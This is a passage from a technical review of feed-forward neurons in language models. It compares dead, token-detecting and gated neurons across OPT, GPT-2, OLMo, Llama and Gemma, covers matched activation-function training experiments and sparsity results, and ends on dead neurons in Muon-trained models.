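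Other work on GPT-2 shows how much the threshold matters. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, Balogh (2026, *Darkness Visible*) counted a neuron as firing when the absolute value of its output exceeded 0.1. GELU outputs can be as low as −0.17, so pre-activations between about −1.5 and −0.25 also count as firing. One neuron fired on 70.9% of 512,000 tokens. Its outputs form two clusters, one around 0.3 and one above 1.5, and raising the threshold to 1, between the clusters, lowers the share to 11.3%. Placing the threshold in a gap like this is better justified than choosing a round number, but not every neuron has such a gap.

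It would be easy to count exactly how many neurons in Pythia's first layer never have a positive pre-activation. The layer's neurons depend only on the current token, and the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so running each entry through the layer once would give every activation they can have. This would identify the neurons that are never positive without a test corpus or an allowance for rare patterns, and it would also give a complete list of the layer's token detectors. The method could not be used on deeper layers, which have far too many possible inputs to list.

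## Weights and activations in gated models: Llama, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen

Researchers can compare gated neurons by their weights without deciding when a neuron is off. Gerstner and Schütze used weights to classify every neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi families. They compared the directions that each neuron reads from the residual stream with the direction it writes back. The method needs no text and takes less than a minute per model, but it can't show how often a neuron fires or on which tokens.

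### Enrichment and depletion

The comparison uses the cosine between two weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. OLMo-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. Gerstner and Schütze treat a cosine as clearly different from zero only if it is beyond ±0.5, so chance can't explain the neurons that pass this threshold.

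In an enrichment neuron, the input weights and the output vector point in similar directions, so the neuron adds more of what it detects. In a depletion neuron, they point in roughly opposite directions, so the neuron removes part of what it detects. Suppose both vectors have length 1, their cosine is 0.6 and the gate value after SiLU is 1. If the residual stream's component along the input weights is 2, the activation is 2 and the output raises that component by 1.2. If the component is −2, the output lowers it by 1.2, so the neuron strengthens both positive and negative components. With a cosine of −0.6, it would weaken both.

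Gerstner and Schütze also compare the gate weights with the output vector. They call enrichment or depletion conditional when the two are roughly perpendicular, because the gate then responds to a different direction from the one the neuron writes. The table gives the counts for OLMo-7B.

| Class | Cosine of input weights and output vector | Gate weights and output vector | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
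| Enrichment | above 0.5 | aligned or opposed | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | roughly perpendicular | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | aligned or opposed | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | roughly perpendicular | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | aligned or opposed | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | roughly perpendicular | 192,377 | 54.6% |

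In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, but the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. In all 12 models, the median cosine between input weights and output vector is generally positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end, except in the first layer, where the pattern varies considerably between models.

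The class sizes depend on the cut-off. Many orthogonal output neurons have cosines slightly above or below zero, so a lower cut-off would move some of them into the enrichment and depletion classes. The cosines are rarely close to 1, so enrichment neurons add something related to what they detect, not an exact copy. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early ones help the model recall facts, for example by adding "Dublin" when they detect "Ireland", but they had not tested this by switching the neurons off. A later paper by Gerstner and others, *Weakening Neurons* (2026), uses the terms "strengthening" and "weakening" neurons instead and compares real pairs of input and output vectors with mismatched ones, according to Oh and colleagues.

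### Does this conflict with OPT?

In OPT, over 80% of token detectors have output vectors that point away from their triggers, and these detectors are in the first half of the network. Gerstner and Schütze cite this result and one from GPT-2 as a reason to doubt that findings on ungated models apply to gated ones.

This result is compatible with the OPT result, however. Token detectors make up about 0.2% of the neurons in OPT-66B. If OLMo-7B had the same share and each one suppressed the token that triggers it, about 800 of its 352,256 neurons would do so, far too few to change the median in most layers.

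The two studies also measure different things. Voita and colleagues compared a neuron's output vector with its trigger token, while Gerstner and Schütze compared it with the neuron's input weights, which can have large components outside the direction of the trigger's embedding. Suppose a token's embedding is e = (1, 0), a ReLU neuron's input weights are w = (0.6, 0.8) and its output vector is v = (−0.2, 0.98). The token gives a pre-activation of 0.6, so the neuron fires. The cosine between w and v is 0.66, which is enough to count as enrichment, but e·v is −0.2, so the neuron also suppresses its trigger.

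GPT-2 contrasts more directly with gated models, because Gurnee and colleagues found strong opposition between input weights and output vectors mainly in its early neurons. Oh and colleagues later found opposition across whole early layers of other GELU models, which they trained themselves and which have 29 to 405 million parameters. In most of these models, almost no neurons in the early layers strengthen what they read, but between a quarter and a half do in the second half of the network. This is roughly the reverse of the order in gated models.

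These GELU models use rotary position encoding, as Llama does, so position encoding is unlikely to explain the difference. The gate is a more obvious candidate, though the models also differ in size and training data.

Part of the difference may come from the measure itself. A closed gate reverses a gated neuron's response to its input reading, so a conditional enrichment neuron weakens what it reads whenever its gate is closed. Suppose its gate reading is −1 on 90% of tokens and 1 on the rest. The average gate value after SiLU is 0.9 × (−0.269) + 0.1 × 0.731, or about −0.17, so on average the neuron weakens what it reads. If the gate reading on the other 10% of tokens is 3 instead of 1, the average is about 0.04, and the neuron slightly strengthens what it reads on average.

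Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging each neuron's actual sensitivity to its input over sample texts. In their larger GELU models, this average has the same sign as the weight-based measure for 96% to 99% of neurons. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, which uses SwiGLU, the weights indicate strengthening. But by the averaged measure, the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in every layer except the last mostly oppose their input. The contrast between gated and ungated models is therefore probably smaller in practice than the weights suggest.

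The weights may still be a better guide than the activations for comparing gated neurons with OPT's detectors. This is because Voita and colleagues examined what a detector outputs when it fires, and a gated neuron responds most strongly when its gate is open.

Some evidence of erasure does not depend on classifying neurons. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which traces how components of language models carry predictions, reports that the bottom two layers erase the input token and store it in directions that don't correspond to tokens. This resembles the removal that Voita and colleagues proposed, but whole layers can erase a token even if none of their neurons is a clean token detector.

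### Neurons that respond to particular names

A direct test would be to find token detectors in a gated model and check whether each one's activation times its output vector points away from its trigger. The activation has to be included because it can be negative, which reverses the vector's direction. *Through the Looking Glass* finds that in gated models nearly half of the components carrying a prediction have negative activations, so an analysis that ignores the sign identifies the wrong tokens.

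Gerstner and Schütze describe some neurons in OLMo-7B that allow a rough version of this test. They noticed these neurons for various reasons, such as a strong response to a particular name. The eleven in the fifth of the model's 32 layers respond to "Philippines", "Denmark", "Muhammad", "Egypt", "Ireland", "Vietnam", "Xbox", "iPhone", "Thailand", "Italy" and "Massachusetts".

The "Italy" neuron's gate weights point towards the embeddings of "Italy" and "Rome", and its input weights point away from them. On "Italy", the gate reading should therefore be positive and the input reading negative, making the activation negative. The output vector also points away from "Italy", so multiplying it by a negative activation adds "Italy" to the residual stream. The neuron therefore strengthens the token that triggers it, unlike OPT's "weather" neuron, which suppresses its trigger.

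These examples show that a SwiGLU model has early name-specific neurons and that some of them strengthen their triggers. We can't tell from them what share of such neurons strengthen their triggers, because all eleven come from a list of conditional enrichment neurons. Gerstner and Schütze call most of these weight analyses "quick and dirty". They don't report how often each neuron fires on other tokens, so we can't tell whether any would pass the OPT 95% test.

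OLMo-7B has separate matrices for embedding tokens and scoring predictions, which may help explain why strengthening a trigger does no harm. OPT uses one matrix for both, so adding a token's embedding also makes the model more likely to repeat that token immediately. In OLMo-7B, most of the country names appeared only when Gerstner and Schütze used the embedding matrix, and adding "Italy" in that form need not make the model predict "Italy" again. But the shared matrix is probably not the whole explanation for OPT's difference, since Gemma 2 also uses a single matrix and still has mostly enrichment in its early and middle layers.

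A gate can make a token detector more selective. If an ungated GELU neuron has a pre-activation of 3 on its trigger token and 0.2 on another token, its activation is about 26 times as large on the trigger. If a SwiGLU neuron's gate and linear projections both take these values, its activation is about 390 times as large on the trigger, because the neuron multiplies the linear projection by the SiLU of the gate projection.

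Many neurons seem to use this. Gerstner and Schütze found that a neuron's gate and input weights are usually close to perpendicular, yet often detect the same concept, which they call double checking. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that responds whenever the dot product with (1, 0) is positive covers half of the plane, while one that responds only when the dot products with both vectors are positive covers a quarter. The gate can therefore make a detector sharp without exact zeros.

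### The "again" neuron and phrase completion

GLUScope, a tool by Gerstner and Schütze, separates the four combinations of positive and negative readings. It is most useful for neurons such as number 9,634 in OLMo-7B's last layer. This neuron's gate and input weights have a cosine of 0.72, and both point away from "again". Its output vector points towards "again" and has a cosine of −0.85 with the input weights, so this is a depletion neuron.

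The neuron often activates negatively. This is surprising because the two readings are so similar that one would expect them usually to have the same sign and the activation to be mostly positive. The table shows what the neuron does in each case.

| Gate reading | Input reading | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | promotes it | no clear pattern, such as "door" followed by "often" |
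| positive | negative | suppresses it | the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | positive | suppresses it | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | promotes it | "again" is correct or plausible, as after "once" |

In an earlier version of the data, the neuron's largest activations in each direction were about 5.1 when it suppressed "again" and 3.5 when it promoted that word, both with an open gate. These activations occurred in text before "Meanwhile" and "often", so someone who looked only at them might conclude that the neuron deals with adverbs in general.

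Activations are smaller when both readings are negative because SiLU never falls below about −0.28, which limits the activation to 0.28 times the size of the input reading. To reach 3.5, the input reading would have to be about −12.5. If the two readings were always equal, the activation would peak at about 0.48 when both were near −2.2, then shrink as they became more negative. The neuron would boost "again" most when the word was already moderately likely, and less when it was very likely. This is only an approximation, since the real readings are similar but not equal.

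Other late neurons in OLMo-7B also complete set phrases. One in the third-to-last layer has its largest activation on "or" in "here or" and promotes "there". Another, one layer earlier, has its largest activation after "Oh" where the text continues with "well". These neurons respond to short sequences, but Gerstner and Schütze chose them for their readable output vectors and describe only their strongest examples. They may fire on many unrelated sequences too, which would make them less selective than OPT's trigram detectors. They are also near the end of the network and affect the next word directly, whereas detectors in OPT's first half can pass information to many later layers.

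Switching off neurons one at a time can miss their role in behaviour like this if several do the same job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined six neurons that together handle "an" before a vowel. The researchers removed all other neurons from the six layers involved, apart from some that are always active, and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. The distance was 4.56 without any of the six neurons and 0.06 with all of them. Restoring a single neuron in layer 14 reduced it to 0.68, and adding one from layer 5 reduced it to 0.07. Yet removing only the layer-14 neuron from the full group barely changed the predictions, because the others compensated. This problem can arise in both gated and ungated models.

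### How common are readable neurons?

Random samples can show how common such neurons are, which hand-picked cases can't. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared feed-forward neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a layer's output as a combination of a few learned features, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning.

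One of the researchers inspected 50 random neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B without knowing where each came from. For each neuron, the researcher saw the ten texts that activated it most strongly in a sample of 200 million tokens. Six neurons responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word, punctuation or digits. Eight responded to broader concepts, and the other 36 had no clear pattern. The counts for 50 sparse autoencoder features were almost the same, at 6, 9 and 35.

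Six out of 50 is 12%, and with such a small sample the true share could be from about 6% to 24%. Even the low end is far above the 0.2% of neurons in OPT-66B that are token detectors, but this test was much looser, because digits and punctuation counted and weaker activations on other tokens didn't disqualify a neuron. Looking only at the ten texts with the strongest activations would also miss a behaviour like that of the "again" neuron, so some of the 36 neurons may have a readable function at lower activations.

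The researcher also guessed the source of each item and correctly identified 86% of the neurons. They were recognizable by their small, highly variable activations rather than by what they responded to. When the study kept only the ten largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, the success rate fell to 28%, close to chance for four possible sources. So these gated neurons have a background of small activations where a ReLU neuron could output zero.

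The study also provides some evidence on dead neurons. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, 99.9% and 100% of neurons had a positive activation at least once. This is a weak test, because randomly initialised models also score 100%, and a neuron whose gate never opens would pass as soon as its input reading was negative. In a much stricter test that kept only the ten largest activations, 98.4% of Gemma's neurons and 99.2% of Llama's still appeared at least once. These shares did not change when the study multiplied each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector. So neither layer can resemble the layers of OPT-66B in which over 70% of neurons never fire. But OPT's dead neurons are in the first half of the network, so early layers would be a better place to look for similar neurons in Gemma and Llama.

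*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses weights to separate the different meanings of a single neuron. It projects a weight vector onto the vocabulary and calculates the kurtosis of the token scores, which is high when a few scores are extreme. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, but in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one score 30 standard deviations from the average raises it to about 18.5.

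ROTATE turns the weight vector towards a nearby direction with higher kurtosis, identifies the tokens that stand out, excludes them and starts again. It does this 50 times for each vector. Each resulting direction, called a vocabulary channel, relates to a small group of tokens. It was tested on 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B.

To test whether the channels matter when the model under study runs, a language model was used to write texts that matched a channel's description and others that did not. For 46% to 71% of the channels, depending on the layer, the neuron activated significantly more on the matching texts, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing a channel from a neuron's gate weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts associated with that channel, while its other activations hardly changed.

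A typical gated neuron therefore seems to respond to several separate groups of tokens. *NeuronScope* (2026) similarly assigns up to three meanings to single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, whose fifth layer includes neurons for place names and brand names. However, ROTATE's results don't show how many functions a neuron has, because the method produces a channel in each of its 50 rounds whether or not the neuron has 50 functions. The closest counterpart to a token detector would be a neuron with one dominant channel, but Avrahamy and colleagues don't report how many of these there are.

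Vocabulary methods may also work poorly in early layers, where OPT has most of its token detectors. In Llama, Avrahamy and colleagues tested layers 18 and 22, because the residual stream there is most closely aligned with the matrix that scores predictions. An early Llama neuron could therefore detect one word perfectly and still appear uninterpretable with this method. Gemma uses the same matrix for input embeddings and predictions, so they could also test layer 4, where 46% of the channels passed.

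### Position and the first token

None of these studies counted positional neurons, so they provide no figures for Llama, OLMo, Gemma or Qwen that could be compared with OPT's. Their methods would probably also miss such neurons. Projecting weights onto the vocabulary can't reveal a position, because a position is not a token. A positional neuron could also belong to any of Gerstner and Schütze's six classes. A person reading ten example texts would probably label a neuron that switches on at position 1,000 as having no clear pattern.

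The GLUScope code could be adapted to look for positional neurons. It already records the sign of every gate reading in OLMo-7B, but adds up the counts over all positions. Keeping a separate count for each of the 1,024 positions would require storing about 361 million numbers, which is only roughly 1.4 gigabytes. The texts would also have to be the same length. The existing texts average about 440 tokens, so only the longer ones reach the later positions, and a neuron that responds to a type of text common among long documents could look positional.

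The first position would be easier to study. In a model with causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself, and rotary encoding has no effect because there is no distance to encode. The token's vector therefore depends only on which token it is, even in the last layer. If every text starts with the same marker, each neuron always has the same activation there. To separate the effect of position from that of the marker, one could run every vocabulary entry through the model as a one-token text and compare the activations with those for the same tokens later in ordinary texts. A neuron that is strongly active on nearly all the one-token texts but rarely elsewhere responds to the first position itself.

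*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports extremely large values at the first position, which are a good reason to expect such neurons. A gated neuron is well suited to producing these values, because when its two readings are large and positive, doubling both roughly quadruples its activation.

Gerstner and Schütze found 21 neurons in OLMo-7B whose output vectors point strongly in a direction that makes an attention head attend to the marker at the start of the text. This effectively switches the head off. The neurons themselves can fire anywhere in the text, so they are not positional neurons in the OPT sense.

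## Training experiments that change the activation function

OPT, GPT-2 and Llama differ in much more than their activation functions, so comparing their neurons is not a controlled test. The table lists the main differences, using Llama 7B from 2023 to represent the Llama family.

| | OPT | GPT-2 | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU | SwiGLU |
| Position encoding | learned vectors | learned vectors | rotary |
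| Bias terms | yes | yes | no |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the mean |
| Neurons per layer, relative to the length of the residual stream | 4 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| Training text | about 180 billion tokens | about 40 GB of web pages | about 1 trillion tokens |

Any of these could affect the number of dead, n-gram-detecting or positional neurons. For example, a large negative bias can keep a neuron off on most tokens. Llama's neurons have no bias, so they would need a nearly constant component in the residual stream for the same effect.

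The effect of the activation function can also depend on the rest of the architecture. *ReLU's Revival* reports that in language models without LayerNorm, ReLU's perplexity was 8.2% better than GELU's, although GELU is usually preferred. The results of a carefully matched experiment on one architecture may therefore not carry over to another. OPT-350M, which has no dead neurons and an unusual order of normalisation, is another reason for caution.

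Training otherwise identical models with different activation functions avoids most of these problems. Several groups did this between 2022 and 2024, mostly to make models faster, because a program can skip the weights of a neuron that outputs zero on the current token. They therefore measured sparsity per token, which is not the same as counting dead neurons.

### Sparse on each token, dead on none

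Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are silent on a given token, usually averaged over many tokens. A dead neuron is silent on all of them. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the text contains 20 equally common kinds of token. The table compares two ways the layer could be 95% sparse.

| Which neurons fire | Silent on a given token | Silent on every token |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of token activates its own five neurons | 95% | 0% |
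| The same five neurons fire on every token | 95% | 95% |

Sparsity sets only an upper limit on the share of dead neurons, since a dead neuron is inactive on every token. At 95% sparsity, anywhere from none to 95% of the neurons could be dead.

*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that 97% of neurons in OPT-6.7B are inactive on an average token, but only about half stay inactive throughout the first 150 tokens of a text. So at most about half of the neurons can be dead.

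Half is still far more than expected by chance. If every neuron fired independently on 3% of tokens, only about 1% (0.97^150) would remain unused after 150 tokens. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that nearby tokens reuse the same neurons, but unequal firing rates would have the same effect. If half the neurons were dead and the others each fired on 6% of tokens, half would also remain unused. Running the same count over millions of tokens from many texts, as Voita and colleagues did, would distinguish these explanations.

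### Matched models trained from scratch

Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran the closest experiment to a controlled comparison of OPT and GPT-2. They trained OPT-1.3B from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, once with each of four activation functions from the Swish family, z·σ(βz): SiLU (β = 1), a close approximation of GELU (β = 1.7), a function nearer to ReLU (β = 8), and ReLU itself. The four models performed very similarly, though the ReLU model sometimes needed slightly more training to catch up. Sparsity increased steadily from SiLU to ReLU.

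The smooth functions in this family differ only in the scale of their input and output, because z·σ(βz) = SiLU(βz)/β. A model with β = 8 computes the same function as a SiLU model whose input weights and biases are eight times as large and whose output vectors are an eighth as long. The smooth models can therefore all represent the same neurons, so their different sparsity must come from training, for instance from the size of the initial weights or from weight decay.

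The pre-activations of the four models started with the same distribution and gradually diverged. They ended up more concentrated around zero with ReLU and more spread out with SiLU. The rescaling would lead us to expect this, since a SiLU neuron needs larger pre-activations to switch as sharply. It is also evidence against the concern that pre-activations stay closer to zero in smooth models than in ReLU models, a difference that would distort the OPT token test.

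*ReLU² Wins* reports the corresponding experiment for Llama-style models. Zhang and colleagues trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, all with rotary position encoding and RMSNorm. The ungated models had 8,192 neurons per layer and the gated ones 5,376, which kept the parameter counts equal.

| Function | Gate | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | 48.85% |
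| Squared ReLU | no | 50.48% |
| ReGLU (ReLU on the gate) | yes | 50.36% |
| SwiGLU | yes | 50.53% |

ReGLU and SwiGLU differ only in the activation function applied to the gate, and their scores differ by 0.17 points. Adding a gate to ReLU raised the score by 1.5 points, but squaring ReLU without adding a gate raised it by about as much. The weak result for plain ReLU does not contradict Mirzadeh and colleagues, who compared ReLU only with other ungated functions.

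The SwiGLU model was less sparse than the other three. Leaving out the 95% of neurons that added the shortest vectors on each token changed the layer output by about 20% in the squared-ReLU model and by nearly twice as much in the ReLU and ReGLU models. At any given sparsity, the output changed most in the SwiGLU model.

In *Turbo Sparse*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied ReLU to both of the values that a gated neuron multiplies together, a design they call dReLU. They compared it with SwiGLU in models with 300 million parameters, trained on only 5 billion tokens. The training losses were 3.154 for dReLU and 3.146 for SwiGLU, and average accuracy on a set of standard tasks was 42.2% for both. Keeping only the largest activations on each token harmed SwiGLU much more than dReLU. With 80% of activations set to zero, dReLU's perplexity stayed at 28.45, while SwiGLU's rose from 28.48 to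 36.28. With 90% set to zero, perplexity was 29.19 for dReLU and 112.36 for SwiGLU.

A dReLU neuron can also die more easily than a ReGLU neuron. The gradient for each reading's weights contains the other reading's ReLU output as a factor, so none of the neuron's weights learn from a token on which either reading is negative. If the gate reading is positive only on nouns and the input reading is positive only on verbs, the neuron is dead, even though each reading is often positive. A ReGLU neuron with the same readings would have a negative activation on nouns and would keep learning. Song and colleagues do not report how many dReLU neurons died.

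### More training data widens the gap

*Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) tracked sparsity during training. The study trained gated models at five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with one model using ReLU on the gate and another using SiLU at each size. It counted a neuron as active if the vector it added was longer than a threshold, which was raised until omitting all shorter vectors increased perplexity by 1%.

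With more training data, the share of active neurons fell in the ReLU models and rose in the SiLU models. If D is the number of training tokens in billions, the curves that fit the measurements best are

- ReLU: A = A₀ + exp(b − c·D^α)
- SiLU: A = A₀ − c/D^α

where A is the active share, A₀ is the value it approaches with unlimited data, and b, c and α are constants for each model. For the two 1.2-billion-parameter models, the published constants give these values:

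| Training tokens | Active neurons, ReLU | Active neurons, SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.8% | 32.4% |
| 100 billion | 9.2% | 37.6% |
| unlimited | 7.8% | 38.2% |

The limits hardly depend on model size. They lie between 6% and 8% for all ReLU models and between 38% and 41% for all SiLU models. A larger ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on nearly 800 billion tokens, has a limit of 6.5%. The ReLU and SiLU models performed similarly. At 1.2 billion parameters, the ReLU model scored 60.0% on commonsense tasks and 53.2% on reading comprehension, compared with 59.6% and 54.8% for the SiLU model.

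Because the trends run in opposite directions, a comparison between a ReLU and a SiLU model depends on how much text each has seen. Llama 7B trained on several times as much text as OPT, and that alone could make the two look more different. The shape of a model matters too. Luo and colleagues trained nine 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU models and found that the share of active neurons rose with the ratio of layer width to depth, then levelled off at around 8% once the ratio reached about 114.

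The falling share in ReLU models may reflect neurons becoming more selective rather than more of them dying. Luo and colleagues favour specialisation as the explanation. Their account allows for dead neurons, but they did not count them. They did record how often each neuron was active, and the distribution of these frequencies was similar across model sizes on average but varied in the first and last layers. This variation could be important because OPT's dead neurons are in the first half of the network and become more common as model size increases.

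The same study shows that counting exact zeros understates how many neurons in a ReLU model are effectively inactive. In the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, the share of active neurons was 61% lower under the perplexity criterion than under a count of non-zero activations. More than half of the neurons with non-zero activations therefore contributed almost nothing, much like GELU neurons with slightly negative pre-activations.

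### Converting trained models to ReLU

Replacing the smooth function in a trained model with ReLU and continuing training takes less compute than training a new model. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with Llama 7B and with Falcon 7B, which is an ungated GELU model, using 30 billion tokens for the extra training.

| Model | Zero activations before | Zero activations after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
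|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 1% | 94% | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B | 0% | 62% | 68.4% | 67.1% |

The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during the extra training, so Falcon's neurons must have had negative pre-activations on roughly 94% of tokens before the switch to ReLU. ReLU only turned their small negative outputs into zeros. The 94% is close to the 97% in OPT-6.7B, a model of similar size. Much of the apparent difference in sparsity between ReLU and GELU models therefore comes from counting only exact zeros.

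The evidence is less direct for individual neurons because the distribution combines many of them. Some could have become less active and others more active without changing it. The small loss of accuracy may mean that some negative outputs were useful, although Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the extra training was too short. Zhang and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens to convert Llama 2, and they also attribute their loss of accuracy to a lack of data. Average accuracy fell by 3.1 points at 7 billion parameters, 1.8 at 13 billion and 6.1 at 70 billion.

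For Llama, the 62% is the share of gates that were already closed. Neurons with closed gates can still be active, so conversion also removes whatever they contributed.

Many positive gate values are only slightly above zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated that replacing Llama's ReLU with max(0, z − 1) would set about 95% of gate values to zero, and accuracy after further training was about the same as with ordinary ReLU. If 62% of gate values are below 0 and 95% are below 1, about a third lie in between. Song and colleagues report a sparsity of only 71% for a similar conversion of Llama 2, so the share probably depends on the model and the size of the shift.

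If a neuron's gate reading was negative on every token before conversion, the neuron is truly dead afterwards. One could find such neurons without converting the model, by recording the signs of its gate readings over a large corpus.

Some conversions create sparsity that the original model did not have. Song and colleagues replaced SwiGLU with dReLU in Mistral 7B and trained it on another 150 billion tokens, after which 90% of activations were zero. When the gate is open and the up projection is negative, the original model produces a large negative activation, but dReLU produces zero. Many of the new zeros therefore replaced strong outputs, and training had to compensate for their loss. The model's average benchmark score rose from 61.6 to 63.7, but the additional training data probably helped, since the largest gain was in mathematics and two commonsense scores fell.

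*ProSparse* (2024) similarly reached 89% sparsity in Llama 2 7B by adding a gradually increasing penalty on activations after the switch to ReLU. These results show how sparse a model can become with little loss of performance, but they are poor evidence of how many neurons were nearly silent before the switch.

Published sparsity figures range from 0% to 70% even for unconverted Llama models, and they are comparable only when they use the same criterion. Mirzadeh and colleagues report 0% for the original Llama 7B, and Song and colleagues report 40% for Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues could leave out 70% of Llama 2 7B's neurons on each token with little loss.

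Researchers have continued to run matched training experiments since 2025. Loshchilov and Ginsburg, for example, compared the loss and speed of squared ReLU and SwiGLU models at up to 30 billion parameters. Other recent work keeps the original activation function. Szatkowski and colleagues point out that converting a model to a different activation function often requires extra training and can harm the model. They instead measure how much sparsity existing models tolerate.

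### An activation function designed for readable neurons

Sparsity does not reveal what neurons respond to. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested whether changing the activation function could make neurons easier to interpret. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax weight, so the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(zᵢ) = zᵢ × exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

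If four neurons have pre-activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1, their outputs are about 2, 0, 2 and 0. If all four are at 1, each outputs only 0.25. The function therefore shrinks patterns spread across many neurons more than patterns that a few neurons represent strongly. On its own, it made models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller, but adding an extra LayerNorm after it fixed this. In models with up to about 50 billion parameters, the loss stayed within roughly 0.01 of that of otherwise identical baselines.

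The researchers looked at text snippets that strongly activated 60 random neurons from each model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose from 33% to 42%, which could easily be due to chance with so few neurons. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model, so the activation function probably did not cause the whole gain.

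Many of the readable neurons in early SoLU layers resemble OPT's n-gram detectors. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending", and others each respond to the word "die" in only one language, either German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in interpreting early neurons in their ordinary models, despite considerable effort.

This suggests that an activation function can affect whether a short phrase gets its own recognisable neuron. But the test covers only strong activations, which later made Elhage and colleagues more pessimistic about it. They also found evidence that SoLU hides some features in small activations, which the extra LayerNorm then scales back up. The 95% rule for OPT is stricter because it also counts weak activations, so some of these neurons might fail it.

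### No matched count of the three populations

None of these studies counts dead neurons, token detectors or positional neurons in models that differ only in their activation function. Cetin and colleagues counted dead neurons in matched runs, but all of them used ReLU on the gate.

The closest substitute is a ranking by Zhang and colleagues of how often neurons are active in their four 1.3-billion-parameter models. If 70% of a layer's neurons were dead, the other 30% would account for all of its activity. They found no small group of neurons that dominated in this way, whichever activation function the model used. So none of the four models, including the ReLU model, probably has layers with as many dead neurons as the most affected layers in OPT-66B. However, the sample was only about 131,000 tokens, and the ranking would not reveal a small share of dead neurons.

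Every model of about 7 billion parameters that Zhang and colleagues examined had some layers in which a minority of neurons was much more active than the rest. In the lower layers of OPT-6.7B, the most active 20% of neurons accounted for over 80% of activations. They suggest that the 1.3-billion-parameter models may be too small to show this pattern. If so, a count of dead neurons in matched models would also need larger models.

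Token detectors and positional neurons would be easier to compare, because both occur in small OPT models. Zhang and colleagues have released their four models, so other researchers could run the OPT tests on them without training anything. If the tests used the sign of the gate value in both the SwiGLU and the ReGLU model, they would show how much of any difference comes from the activation function, since the two models have the same gate design and number of neurons.

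## Dead neurons in gated models trained with the Muon optimiser

*Aurora*, a study by Dewulf, Pai and colleagues at Tilde Research, found dead neurons in SwiGLU and GeGLU models, even though the smooth curves of these functions leave some gradient for almost any input. Dewulf and colleagues trace the problem to Muon, an optimiser that replaces AdamW for the weight matrices inside a model's layers. Muon has become popular for very large models, and they cite DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

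### How Muon sizes its updates

AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as the others. Muon works on a whole matrix at once. In the gate projection, for example, each row holds one neuron's gate weights. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Muon averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix M, which has one row per neuron.
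2. It factors M into UΣVᵀ. U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strong the gradient is in each direction.
3. It drops Σ and keeps UVᵀ, the polar factor. This is the nearest matrix to M whose singular values all equal 1. Practical versions approximate it with a series of matrix multiplications.
4. It multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights.

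The third step makes all directions equally strong, but neurons can still get updates of different sizes. If a matrix has no more rows than columns, the rows of its polar factor normally have length 1, so every neuron gets an update of the same size. The gate and up projections are usually tall, with more neurons (m) than entries in the residual stream (n). The squared lengths of the m rows then add up to only n, and some rows can be close to zero.

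The squared length of row i of U is that neuron's row leverage score, ℓᵢ. It equals the squared length of the neuron's row in the update and averages n/m over the layer. Dewulf and colleagues prove that if row i of M has length at most ε, then

ℓᵢ ≤ ε² / σ²,

where σ is the smallest singular value of M.

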